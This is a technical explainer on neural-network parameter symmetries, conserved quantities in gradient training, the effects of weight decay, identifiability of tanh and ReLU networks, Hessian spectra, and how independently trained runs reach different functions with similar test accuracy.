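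Not every continuous symmetry gives a conserved quantity. In *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) show that a linear network with two 2 × 2 weight matrices has a four-dimensional family of symmetries but only three independent conserved quantities. Rotation has no corresponding conserved quantity because its velocity is not the gradient of any function. The flow never points along the rotation, but movements in other directions can combine into a net rotation, much as a car that cannot drive sideways can still move into a space beside it by steering back and forth.

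In attention layers, the conserved quantities are the matrices QᵀQ - KᵀK and VᵀV - OᵀO for each head. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, proved that a layer with one head has no other conserved quantities, and Tran and colleagues extended this to several heads. With rotary encoding, only one number from the query-key matrix is still conserved for each pair of coordinates, the difference between the sums of squares of the matching columns of Q and K. For a head of width 64, this reduces the conserved query-key numbers from 2,080 to 32. A SwiGLU unit conserves the difference between the sums of squares of its outgoing and value-branch weights. Ordinary hidden layers with the smooth activations GELU or SiLU conserve nothing.

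### Finite steps and noisy gradients

Real training takes steps of finite size, and these do not conserve a² - b² exactly. In the two-weight example, one step of gradient descent gives

new (a² - b²) = (1 - 4η²(ab - 1)²) × old (a² - b²).

The terms proportional to η cancel, as they do in gradient flow, but the η² terms remain. The change is large when both the step and the loss are large, and it stops when the loss reaches zero.

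| Training from (2, 0) | End point | a² - b² at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | (2.06, 0.49) | 4 |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.1 | (2.02, 0.50) | 3.83 |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.3 | (1.03, 0.97) | 0.11 |
| Simplified Adam, very small steps | (2.41, 0.41) | 5.66 |

The run with η = 0.3 cannot settle at (2.06, 0.49), where the gradient flow did, because the largest Hessian eigenvalue there is about 8.9. Gradient descent is stable at a minimum only if that eigenvalue is at most 2/η, here about 6.7. The run overshoots the valley, and the high loss after each overshoot shrinks a² - b² quickly. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) studies this regime, in which the largest eigenvalue stays near 2/η and the weights oscillate. It shows that the oscillations push a and b towards balance, and that the imbalance stops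 changing, usually at a nonzero value, once the oscillations stop. For this loss, a stable end point must have |a² - b²| ≤ √(1/η² - 4), which is about 2.7 for η = 0.3.

Stochastic gradient descent computes each gradient on a small batch of examples. The loss on any batch has the same symmetries as the full loss, so every batch gradient is also perpendicular to the valley. Kunin and colleagues conclude that the noise moves the weights along the valley indirectly, through the η² term. If the desired output in the two-weight example fluctuates randomly around 1, the error never stays at zero, and each step multiplies a² - b² by a number slightly below 1. This imbalance therefore decays towards zero, even with steps too small to cause oscillations. *The Map Behind the Flow* analyses this case in detail.

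For stochastic gradient descent in general, Marcotte and colleagues bound the expected drift of a conserved quantity by a constant times the sum of the squared step sizes. With N steps of equal size η, the bound grows as η²N, so halving the step size while doubling the number of steps halves the bound. Tran and colleagues tracked the drift in language models and image classifiers, training ten of each from different random starts, and found that it also scaled as η²N.

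These results apply much less to Adam, the optimiser behind most large language models, which rescales the step for each weight separately. Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified version that moves every weight at the same speed, using only the sign of its gradient. They found no conserved quantities in two-layer linear networks or attention layers, except for |a| - |b| in the two-weight example. Because that difference is conserved, the last row of the table ends further from balance than it began. For most transformers, then, no known conservation law ties the position along the valley to the starting weights.

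### What weight decay leaves

Weight decay adds k(a² + b²) to the two-weight loss, for some positive k:

(ab - 1)² + k(a² + b²).

For a fixed product p = ab, the penalty is smallest when a and b have equal size, where it equals 2k|p|. If k < 1, the total loss (p - 1)² + 2k|p| is then smallest at p = 1 - k, so the valley shrinks to two points, a = b = √(1 - k) and its mirror image. The Hessian at each has 2 on the diagonal and 2 - 4k off it, with eigenvalues 4 - 4k and 4k. The eigenvalue that was zero is now positive, so both points are strict local minima. The network no longer fits the data exactly, because it outputs 1 - k instead of 1.

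If k ≥ 1, the only minimiser is a = b = 0, a network that outputs zero for every input. The loss is still not convex. With k = 1, for example, the Hessian at (1.5, 1.5) has an eigenvalue of -0.5. At k = 1 exactly, the Hessian at the minimiser is also singular, with eigenvalues 0 and 4.

Practitioners use much smaller values of k. Kunin and colleagues trained VGG-16, an image classifier, with a step size of 0.1 and a weight decay that corresponds to k = 0.00005. In the two-weight example, this k gives eigenvalues of about 4 and 0.0002, so the valley floor slopes only slightly. Under gradient flow with weight decay, a² - b² shrinks at the rate 4k, so it takes roughly 50,000 steps of size 0.1 to shrink by a factor of e, about 2.7. A training run may well stop long before it reaches either of the two minimisers.

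Weight decay removes the symmetries that change the sum of squared weights, including ReLU rescaling and the softmax shift. Symmetries that preserve the sum remain, including reorderings, the sign flips of tanh units and all rotations. Between two linear layers, the h² free dimensions fall to h(h - 1)/2, the number of independent rotations. The rotations of the query-key and value-output matrices also remain, as do those of the residual stream if its normalisation layers have no trainable gains.

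Shrinking the incoming weights of a batch-normalised unit lowers the penalty without changing the output. The total loss therefore has no minimiser, because it keeps falling as the weights approach zero, where the normalisation is undefined. Finite steps stop the weights from collapsing, because the gradient of the unpenalised loss is perpendicular to the weights and each step along it makes them slightly longer. Kunin and colleagues show that this lengthening can balance the shrinkage from the penalty, after which the weights keep a constant length and turn by a constant angle per step.

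Some continuous valleys remain under weight decay. A linear network with two hidden units, f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, trained on the same example with the same penalty, has minimisers wherever a₁ = b₁, a₂ = b₂ and a₁² + a₂² = 1 - k. These minimisers form a circle, and rotating the weights moves the network around it. ReLU hidden units don't have this rotation symmetry, but the quarter of the circle where no weight is negative remains. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) gives a general result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If such a network has no spare units, weight decay leaves only the reorderings of a solution's hidden units, apart from degenerate cases. If it has spare units, it can split one unit into several with proportional weights, and the penalty is the same for every split. In the example above, one ReLU unit would be enough,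 and each point on the quarter circle divides it between the two units in a different proportion.

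## When a network's function fixes its weights up to symmetry

Symmetry copies of a network always compute the same function. But two networks may compute the same function even though no reordering, sign flip or rescaling turns one into the other. A weight setting is identifiable if its symmetry copies are the only other weight settings of the same architecture that compute the same function. A hidden symmetry is a change of weights that preserves the function but does not produce a symmetry copy.

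In the two-weight example f(x) = abx, the slope ab determines the function. If (a, b) and (a′, b′) have the same nonzero slope, then a′ = ca and b′ = b/c with c = a′/a, so they are copies. The minimisers of (ab - 1)^2 are therefore all copies of one another. This fails when the slope is zero. The settings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) all compute the zero function, but rescaling can only turn (1, 0) into (c, 0) with c nonzero. If the desired output were 0 instead of 1, the loss would be (ab)^2 and its minimisers would be the two axes, which cross at the origin. Every entry of the Hessian is zero there, so both eigenvalues are zero. Rescaling doesn't explain either of them, because it leaves the origin fixed.

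Computing the zero function takes no hidden units, so the network has a spare unit. Spare units are the most common reason identifiability fails, and in some networks they are the only reason.

### Tanh networks

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that the function of a tanh network with one hidden layer determines its weights up to reorderings and sign flips, provided that the network has minimal width. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) cites the theorem as an early result on the subject. Minimal width means that no network with fewer hidden units computes the same function. A tanh network falls short of this only if

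- a unit has zero outgoing weights, and so contributes nothing;
- a unit has zero incoming weights, and so adds a constant that the output bias could supply;
- two units have equal or exactly opposite incoming weights and biases, and so could merge into one.

Outside these three cases, the functions tanh(u·x + β) of the units and the constant function are linearly independent. If two such networks compute the same function, their difference is a sum of tanh terms that equals zero everywhere. This can happen only if each unit of one network cancels a unit of the other that has the same weights up to a sign flip. Random weights avoid all three cases with probability one.

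Charles Fefferman and Scott Markel extended the result to deeper tanh networks in 1993. Their result, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, is that under certain conditions on the weights, two tanh networks that compute the same function must have the same architecture and the same weights, up to reorderings and sign flips.

### Reading a ReLU network from its kinks

The ReLU case is harder, but its proofs are easier to picture. A ReLU unit switches on where its input crosses zero, and the network's output has a kink there. For a first-layer unit in a network with two inputs, the kinks lie along a straight line.

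Suppose the first layer computes ReLU(x1) and ReLU(x2), and one of the units in the second layer computes ReLU(z) with

z = ReLU(x1) + 2 ReLU(x2) - 1.

The first-layer units have their kinks along the lines x1 = 0 and x2 = 0. The second-layer unit has its kinks where z = 0, a line in three pieces: x1 = 1 where x2 is negative, x1 + 2x2 = 1 where both inputs are positive, and x2 = 1/2 where x1 is negative. It bends at (1, 0) and (0, 1/2), where it crosses the first-layer lines. From a map of the kinks alone, we could tell that the straight lines belong to the first layer and the bent one to the second. The slanted piece also gives the ratio of the two weights, 1 to 2.

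*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) turned this idea into a theorem and an algorithm. The algorithm queries the network along random lines to find points where the slope of the output changes. It fits a flat surface to the kinks around each point and checks whether the kinks still follow that surface far away. If they do, the surface belongs to a first-layer unit, and its equation gives the unit's weights and bias up to a factor. The algorithm then follows the surfaces that bend and computes deeper weights from the bends. In experiments it recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

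The theorem requires that the network compute different linear functions on neighbouring regions of the input space, and that the kink surfaces of any two connected units cross. The first condition fails if, for some inputs, every unit in a layer is off. If ReLU(z) were the only second-layer unit above, the output would be constant wherever z is negative, and the first-layer kinks in that region would not appear in the output.

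A kink also doesn't show on which side its unit is active. Since ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(-z), reversing a unit changes the function by a linear term, and the linear terms of several reversed units can cancel. For example,

ReLU(x) - ReLU(x - 1) and ReLU(-x) - ReLU(1 - x) + 1

are the same function, a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1. The units of the first network are active to the right of their kinks and those of the second to the left, so the networks are not symmetry copies. This is a coincidence of the weights, and changing the first network's second output weight from -1 to -0.9 removes it. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, point out that the reconstruction leaves this ambiguity in the last hidden layer, and they prove that almost all weight settings are free of such cancellations.

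Other theorems show that identifiable networks exist for a given architecture. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, constructed one for every architecture in which no layer is wider than the one before, as long as the input and hidden layers each have at least two units. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, covered the architectures in which no layer is narrower than the input. Grillo and Montúfar removed both restrictions, proving that whenever the input and hidden layers each have at least two units, some open region of weight space contains only identifiable settings.

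The functions of such an architecture therefore form a family whose dimension is the number of weights minus the number of hidden units, because each hidden unit's weights can be rescaled without changing the function. A network with three inputs, hidden layers of six and three units, and one output has 49 weights, counting biases, and 9 hidden units, so its functions form a 40-dimensional family.

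An open region can still be a small part of weight space, so these results do not imply that a particular trained network is identifiable. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) instead gives conditions on two networks of equal widths. If both networks meet the conditions and compute the same function on a suitable domain, which need not be the whole input space, their weights are equal up to reordering and rescaling neurons.

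### Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks

The simplest hidden symmetry is a dead unit, which outputs zero for every input. Its outgoing weights can take any values, and its incoming weights can change freely as long as it stays dead. Dead units can occur without precisely tuned weights. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so a unit in the next layer is dead if its bias and all its incoming weights are negative. If weights and biases are random and equally likely to be positive or negative, this happens to 1 unit in 64 when the previous layer has 5 units, and to 1 in 65,536 when it has 15.

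Grigsby and colleagues list three further mechanisms:

- Two units in consecutive layers may never be active together. The weight between them then has no effect, because either the first unit sends zero or the second ignores what it receives.
- A later layer may flatten distinctions that earlier layers made, which erases the effect of the earlier weights.
- The outputs of a layer may lie in a flat subspace of lower dimension than the layer's width. The weights of a unit in the next layer can then change in any way that makes no difference on that subspace.

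To see how common continuous hidden symmetries are, they drew 5,000 random weight settings for each of several architectures and measured how many independent ways small weight changes could alter the function. This number is the rank of the matrix of output gradients at many random inputs. If it equals the number of weights minus the number of hidden units, there is no continuous hidden symmetry.

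| Inputs and units per layer | Full rank, three hidden layers | Full rank, five hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

Hidden symmetries are therefore more likely in deeper networks and less likely in wider ones. But width has this effect only when the number of inputs grows too. When Grigsby and colleagues kept five inputs and widened only the hidden layers, the share of settings with full rank fell slightly. They suggest that with more inputs, the kink surfaces of connected units are more likely to cross, as Rolnick and Körding's theorem requires. They could not say which mechanism dominates. In some architectures the measured ranks clustered at values one layer width apart, but a dead unit should lower the rank by twice the width, and a pair of units that are never active together should lower it by 1.

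The experiment tested only random initial weights, and trained weights may have more or less freedom. The rank also detects only continuous freedom, so it would miss a discrete coincidence such as the reversed ramp.

Removing redundant units makes a tanh network with one hidden layer identifiable, but this is not enough for deep ReLU networks. Grillo and Montúfar construct an open region of weight settings that have continuous hidden symmetries, even though no narrower network of the same depth can compute the same functions.

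### Duplicate units and spare units

If two units have equal incoming weights and biases, as on the paths between reordered copies, their outgoing weights can vary without changing the network's function as long as their sum stays fixed. In a tanh network, the same holds for two units with opposite incoming weights and biases, except that the difference of their outgoing weights must stay fixed.

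Random starting weights never produce exact duplicate units, but training can produce near-duplicates when a network has more units than its task needs. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* cites 2024 work by Martinelli and colleagues, in which the units of oversized networks clustered around the units of the smallest network that could do the task.

Şimşek and colleagues proved that one spare unit per layer joins the separate copies of a minimal network, and duplicates also explain how. For a tanh network, the spare unit connects the sign-flipped copies as well as the reordered ones. The function tanh(x) can be written as b tanh(ax) in exactly two ways, (a, b) = (1, 1) and (-1, -1), and no path of zero loss connects them. Adding a second unit gives b1 tanh(a1 x) + b2 tanh(a2 x), which allows the following path.

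| Stage | a1 | b1 | a2 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, second unit unused | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second unit turns to the opposite direction | 1 | 1 | -1 | 0 |
| Output weight passes to the second unit | 1 | 0 | -1 | -1 |
| First unit turns round | -1 | 0 | -1 | -1 |
| Output weight passes back | -1 | -1 | -1 | 0 |
| End, second unit unused | -1 | -1 | 0 | 0 |

Each unit's input weight changes only while its output weight is zero. Halfway through the first transfer, the output is 0.5 tanh(x) - 0.5 tanh(-x), which is still tanh(x). The same path works for the two-weight example, with ax in place of tanh(ax), so adding a second unit connects the two branches of the curve ab = 1. Weight decay creates a barrier along the path, because the sum of squared weights rises from 2 to 3.

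A wide network can also contain groups of units that cancel. The units in each group have equal incoming weights and outgoing weights that sum to zero, so the group has no effect on the output, whatever its units compute. According to *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026), the description by Şimşek and colleagues is complete for one-hidden-layer networks that learn to imitate a smaller one. Under certain assumptions about the activation function and the inputs, every solution with zero error over the whole input distribution comes from the smaller network by reordering units, duplicating them and adding cancelling groups.

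### Symmetries on the inputs a layer receives

All these changes of weights preserve the output for every conceivable input. More changes become harmless if we count only the inputs that a layer actually receives. (Networks that agree only on their training examples have more freedom still.)

This matters for networks that researchers deliberately build without permutation symmetry. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) analyses layers with the weight matrix F + D ⊙ W, where W is trainable, F and D are fixed parts of the architecture, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A zero in D freezes the corresponding weight at its value in F. If each unit has a different pattern of frozen weights, swapping two units generally produces a network that the architecture doesn't allow.

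Suppose a layer has two inputs and two units. The first unit can use only x1 and the second only x2, with the other weights frozen at zero, so the architecture has no permutation symmetry. If the data always have x1 = x2, though, both units can compute the same functions of the data, and training could give either role to either unit.

Bürgin and colleagues prove a general version for layers whose inputs lie in a k-dimensional subspace. A unit's behaviour on these inputs depends only on the projection of its weight vector onto the subspace, which can be described by k numbers. If each unit has enough trainable weights to give these k numbers any values, all the units can compute the same set of functions. The proof assumes that the inputs lie exactly in a linear subspace and span it. For ReLU units, it also requires a set of inputs that spans the subspace and contains the negative of each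 of its members. Bürgin and colleagues report qualitatively similar results when the inputs lie only roughly in a subspace.

Interchangeable units can still have different weight-decay penalties. If the data in the example have x2 = 0.1 x1, the second unit needs a weight ten times as large as the first unit's to compute the same function, so its penalty is a hundred times as large. Bürgin and colleagues argue that weight decay, and the tendency of gradient descent to find small weights, can therefore lead independent runs to assign the same roles to the same units. Whether two such networks can be averaged without first aligning their units depends on how large these differences are.

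### The same function with different internal activity

Researchers often record the activity of a network's hidden units to compare how similarly it responds to different inputs. They usually summarize the comparison in a similarity matrix, whose entry for two inputs is the inner product of the two lists of activities. If the network's function does not fix its weights, it may not fix this matrix either.

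The |x| network has hidden units ReLU(x) and ReLU(-x). The inputs -1 and 1 produce the activities (0, 1) and (1, 0), whose inner product is 0. Adding a third unit with a bias of 10 and no other weights changes the activities to (0, 1, 10) and (1, 0, 10), which have an inner product of 100 and a cosine similarity of 0.99. The network still computes |x|, but its hidden activities for the two inputs are now almost identical instead of orthogonal.

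Theiss and colleagues show that the known symmetries of networks with one hidden layer change the hidden activity in only three ways, by adding, duplicating or rescaling the activity patterns of units. For ReLU networks, they study the range of correlations a network's similarity matrix can have with a fixed reference, such as a matrix from brain recordings, while the network's function stays the same. This range widens as units are added, up to limits that do not depend on the function. If the number of test inputs is at most one more than the input dimension, the limits are typically -1 and 1. With ten test inputs, 44 units beyond the minimum are enough to get arbitrarily close to either limit.

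Theiss and colleagues also show when this ambiguity disappears. If a ReLU network is wide enough and its weights satisfy a linear-independence condition, then among all the weight settings related by these symmetries, those with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases have the same similarity matrix. In that matrix, each kink counts in proportion to its contribution to the function. Ordinary training may not reach these settings, because weight decay creates only a slight slope along the set of equally good weights. The analysis covers networks with one hidden layer, and Theiss and colleagues do not claim that their list of symmetries is exhaustive.

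Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, reach a more optimistic conclusion for networks without spare units. They consider two networks that use ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and assume that at two adjacent layers, a linear map plus a constant converts one network's activity exactly into the other's. They prove that the units of the earlier layer then match one by one, up to order and scale, if the task uses them. The task uses a ReLU unit if some inputs turn it on, others turn it off, and its outgoing weights are not all zero. The proof again relies on kinks, because a linear map cannot remove or create one. For minimal solutions to hard tasks, a second theorem requires a linear match only at the last layer, and shows that the activities then also match linearly at every earlier layer.

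If no network of the architecture can reach a given loss with fewer than m used units in a layer of d units, the theorem guarantees a match for at least a fraction m/d of the layer's units. Yamins and Nayebi take this as evidence that hard tasks force different networks, and perhaps brains, towards the same internal structure. Theiss and colleagues object to the general idea that harder tasks narrow the range of solutions, because in practice networks tend to grow with the difficulty of their tasks. The bound has the same problem, since m/d shrinks as the layer gets wider. On a task that needs 90 units, a layer of 100 units must match in at least 90% of them, but a layer of 1,000 is only guaranteed to match in 9%.

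## Equal training loss, different functions

Neural networks also have many minimisers because they are often flexible enough to fit the training data with more than one function. Two weight settings can fit every training example perfectly and still give different outputs for a new input.

The two-weight network f(x) = abx is too small to show this. One training example, input 1 with desired output 1, forces ab = 1, so every minimiser computes f(x) = x. Adding an output bias c gives

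f(x) = abx + c,

and the same example now requires only ab + c = 1. The functions x, 0.5x + 0.5 and the constant 1 all fit it perfectly, but for the input 2 they give 2, 1.5 and 1.

### Counting equations and unknowns

To reach zero training loss, a network with n weights and d scalar targets must satisfy d equations in n unknowns. Each independent equation normally removes one dimension from the set of solutions. The network above has three weights and one equation, so its solutions form a two-dimensional surface. A second training example, input 2 with desired output 2, adds the equation 2ab + c = 2. The two equations together give ab = 1 and c = 0, so the solutions now form a curve. They all compute the same function and differ only by multiplying a and dividing b by the same number.

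*The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) turns this count into a theorem. If n > d, the training inputs are all different, and the errors are smooth functions of the weights, then the set of weights with zero loss generically has dimension n - d. "Generically" means that the result may require an arbitrarily small change to the desired outputs. The theorem also allows the set to be empty.

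The proof uses the map from the n weights to the d errors. Wherever the gradients of the d errors are linearly independent, the solutions form a smooth set of dimension n - d. Sard's theorem guarantees this independence for almost every choice of targets. The two-weight example with target 0 is an exception because the gradient (b, a) is zero at the origin, where the two lines of solutions cross. Changing the target to 0.01 replaces the cross with a smooth hyperbola.

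To guarantee that the set isn't empty, Cooper uses a last hidden layer with at least d units, one for each training input. The activation function is zero for negative inputs and increasing for positive ones. Cooper orders the training inputs along a line and makes one unit switch on just before each input. The output weights can then be set one at a time, because each new unit corrects the error at its own input without changing the network's output at earlier inputs. In practice, networks need far less width. In a sequel, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), Cooper expects exact solutions to exist at much smaller widths.

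The n - d dimensions include the symmetries. For example, the ReLU network with 49 weights and 9 hidden units has a 40-dimensional family of functions. If such a network fits 10 targets, its solutions typically have 39 dimensions. Nine of these only rescale units, and the other 30 change the function. ReLU networks are smooth enough for this count as long as no unit's input is exactly zero on a training example.

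With 45 targets, the formula gives 4 dimensions, which is too few for any typical solution because rescaling alone provides 9. The theorem still holds because a 40-dimensional family cannot fit 45 generic targets. If the targets come from a network of the same architecture, a solution does exist, but the equations overlap and the set of solutions is larger than the formula predicts. *Don't Stop Me Yet* (2026) therefore gives the count as a minimum number of free directions. Even this minimum has exceptions for special targets. For example, f(x) = (a² + b²)x with desired output 0 has two weights and one equation, but its only minimiser is the origin.

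For networks with several outputs, each output of each example counts as a target. A ReLU network that classifies handwritten digits might have 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 512 units and 10 outputs, for a total of 932,362 weights. Fitting 60,000 images exactly imposes 600,000 equations and leaves 332,362 dimensions, of which rescaling accounts for 1,536, or about 0.5%. Almost all of the degeneracy in a network like this one therefore comes from spare capacity, although Zhao and colleagues write that symmetry accounts for much of the degeneracy of minima.

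### Three curves through two points

The extra dimensions allow different functions to fit the same data. For example, with a third hidden unit, hidden biases and an output bias, the |x| network has 10 weights. When it is trained to output 1 at both -1 and 1, the following functions all have zero training loss.

| Function | At -1 | At 0 | At 1 | At 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \|x\| | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
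| the constant 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| \|x\| + 6 ReLU(x - 1.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The last function uses a unit that is off at both training inputs, so its output weight does not affect the training loss. Replacing the 6 with another number can produce any output at x = 2. The solutions near this function form an eight-dimensional set. Three of the dimensions rescale the hidden units, and the other five change the function between or beyond the training inputs.

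These three functions agree on the training inputs but give different outputs at 2, so a user can tell from that output which one training found. Symmetry copies, by contrast, give the same output on every input.

### Measured Hessians

At a point with zero squared-error loss, the Hessian is 2/d times a sum of d rank-one matrices, one for each target. Cooper shows that if the gradients of the errors are linearly independent, the Hessian has exactly d positive eigenvalues and n - d zero eigenvalues, where n is the number of parameters.

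The network abx + c with the single example has eigenvalues 6, 0 and 0 at a = b = 1, c = 0. To first order, moving along the zero-eigenvalue direction (1, -1, 0) rescales a against b and leaves the function unchanged. Moving along the other, (1, 1, -2), keeps the output at x = 1 fixed to first order but changes the output at x = 2. Both eigenvalues are zero, so the spectrum alone can't distinguish symmetry from spare capacity. Distinguishing them requires moving the weights along a flat direction and checking whether the outputs change on new inputs.

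Near-zero eigenvalues can also be mistaken for zero. Suppose the network has two training examples, with inputs 1 and 1.1 and desired outputs equal to the inputs. The data now determine the function, but only barely, and the eigenvalues at the same point are about 6.4, 0.003 and 0. A measurement with limited precision would give zero for the last two.

For large models, researchers can compute Hessian eigenvalues only to limited precision. A model with 168 million weights has a Hessian with 28 quadrillion entries, too many to store in practice, but they can still compute the product of the Hessian with any vector. The Lanczos method starts from a random vector, computes such products repeatedly, and uses the results to estimate how the eigenvalues are distributed. It finds the extreme eigenvalues first and needs many more steps to resolve those near zero.

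In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a language model of this size on 3 billion tokens and ran 1,200 Lanczos steps, enough to resolve eigenvalues about 1.5 million times smaller than the largest. The spectrum often had two parts. The first had about as many eigenvalues as there are tokens in the model's vocabulary (8,192), and came mainly from the layer that turns the model's internal vectors into token scores. The second was a long tail that fell off smoothly with rank. In the Gauss-Newton matrix, the part of the Hessian that cannot have negative eigenvalues, each eigenvalue in the tail was roughly inversely proportional to its rank. The tail had the same shape at batch sizes of 1, 64 and 1,024.

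Most eigenvalues are tiny compared with the largest, but the measurements show no gap between the zero and nonzero ones. Because these estimates have limited precision, *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) leaves the whole cluster near zero out of its counts.

The dimension count does not explain the tail of small eigenvalues in the language model. Training used about 18 tokens per weight, so the model could not fit all its data, and its validation loss levelled off near 2.5. The symmetries of a transformer of this size account for only about 1% of the eigenvalues. The small eigenvalues were also not an artefact of measuring on too little text, because Meterez and colleagues found no significant difference between 10 million and 100 million tokens. Many directions in weight space seem to have a small effect on a few predictions, like the 0.003 in the example above.

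The Hessian also had negative eigenvalues, so the final weights were not at a minimum. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) found large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model, the first such measurement at that scale. They used only 10 Lanczos steps and text that the model may not have trained on, so the result gives some information about the extremes of the spectrum but very little about how many eigenvalues lie near zero. They call the plot "only indicative".

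### Runs that score alike and behave differently

A real network, unlike the |x| example, has a test set, and wild disagreement between training runs would show up there. More often, the problem is that runs do equally well on the test set but differ elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) called this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. In one of their experiments, 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on some kinds of corrupted images.

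Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* that such differences can come in groups. They studied copies of BERT, an early language model, that started from the same pretrained weights and learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer.

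A model can do well on this task by checking whether the two sentences use the same words. A diagnostic test for this shortcut contains pairs such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat", where the words overlap but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Juneja and colleagues sorted the models into two groups by the loss barriers between them, without using the diagnostic test.

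| | Larger group | Smaller group (12 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the ordinary validation set | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy on the diagnostic test | 30.1% | 9.6% |

The smaller group relied much more on the shortcut. More training would probably not have corrected the models well inside this group, because such models stayed in the group throughout training on a second task, where Juneja and colleagues tracked them.

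The groups differed slightly on ordinary data, and the half-point gap is 2.5 times the standard deviation within the larger group. The pattern is also not universal. On the second task, recognising paraphrases, the two groups' diagnostic scores differed by only about one point (43.6 against 42.4). On a third task, judging grammar, one of 48 models stood apart, and it generalised best. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, showed no clear groups and did better on the diagnostic test.

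### Differences between language-model runs

Recent studies repeat all of pretraining, which takes far more compute than fine-tuning. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size had very similar accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks. Only two of the fifty runs were outliers, both at the largest size and both with sudden loss spikes during training.

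Their individual answers were much less similar. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. If two runs spread their answers evenly over four options, a kappa of 0.5 means they choose the same option about 62% of the time. These small models often guess, so some of the disagreement is probably noise on questions that neither run can answer.

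Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full next-token probability distributions of five of these runs per model size. The runs first became more alike, as all of them learned how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they moved apart, although the loss of every run kept falling. After that they slowly became more alike again. The larger models converged faster, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. Rare words and content words, such as nouns and verbs, varied most between runs.

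The mechanisms inside the runs differ too. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined how the 14-million-parameter models work out the meaning of ambiguous words. Performance developed similarly in every run, but the most important attention heads sat in different layers. Permutation symmetry can't explain this, because it only reorders heads within a layer. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that random starting weights give a model preferences for certain tokens, and that traces of these preferences remain detectable throughout training and are distinctive enough to identify the seed.

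### What picks one solution

For the network abx + c and its single training example, the details of training determine which function the network learns. Every row of this table has zero training loss, except that weight decay only approaches zero loss as its penalty shrinks toward zero.

| Training | Start (a, b, c) | Final function | Output at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | (0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0.06x + 0.94 | 1.06 |
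| Gradient flow | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.58x + 0.42 | 1.58 |
| Gradient flow | (0.9, 0.9, 0) | 0.93x + 0.07 | 1.93 |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.3 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.54x + 0.46 | 1.54 |
| Simplified Adam, very small steps | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.68x + 0.32 | 1.68 |
| Minimum with tiny weight decay | any | 1 | 1.00 |

The starting point affects which function training finds because the speed of a and b depends on their size. When both are small, most of the change in the output comes from the bias. Simplified Adam moves all three weights at the same speed, so a and b contribute more. Weight decay favors the constant function because it needs only one nonzero weight, with a sum of squares of 1.

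The step size also limits which functions the network can learn. The only nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian at a solution is 2(a² + b² + 1), which must not exceed the stability limit of 2/η. With η = 0.5, that requires a² + b² ≤ 1, so the slope ab can be at most 0.5. In the plain two-weight example, the same condition only limited where along the valley a run could settle.

Large models also train close to this limit. Meterez and colleagues restarted their language model from saved checkpoints with different step sizes and batch sizes, using a quadratic approximation of the loss. They conclude that most language-model training happens at the edge of stability. The step size sets the limit for large batches, as in the formula above, while gradient noise is the main cause for small and medium batches.

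The choice of optimiser affects the weights a language model learns. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, compared AdamW, the usual form of Adam with weight decay, with Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts whole weight matrices. According to theory, if AdamW converges, the size of every weight stays below a bound set by the weight decay. For Muon, the bound applies instead to how much a weight matrix can stretch any vector. In GPT-2 training, AdamW produced weight matrices that stretched a few directions far more than the others, while Muon's matrices stretched them more evenly. Zhang and colleagues also constructed a small ReLU problem in which the two optimisers end in separate regions of zero loss. The GPT-2 comparison concerns weights, so it does not by itself show that the two models would produce different outputs.

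### Is similar test accuracy enough?

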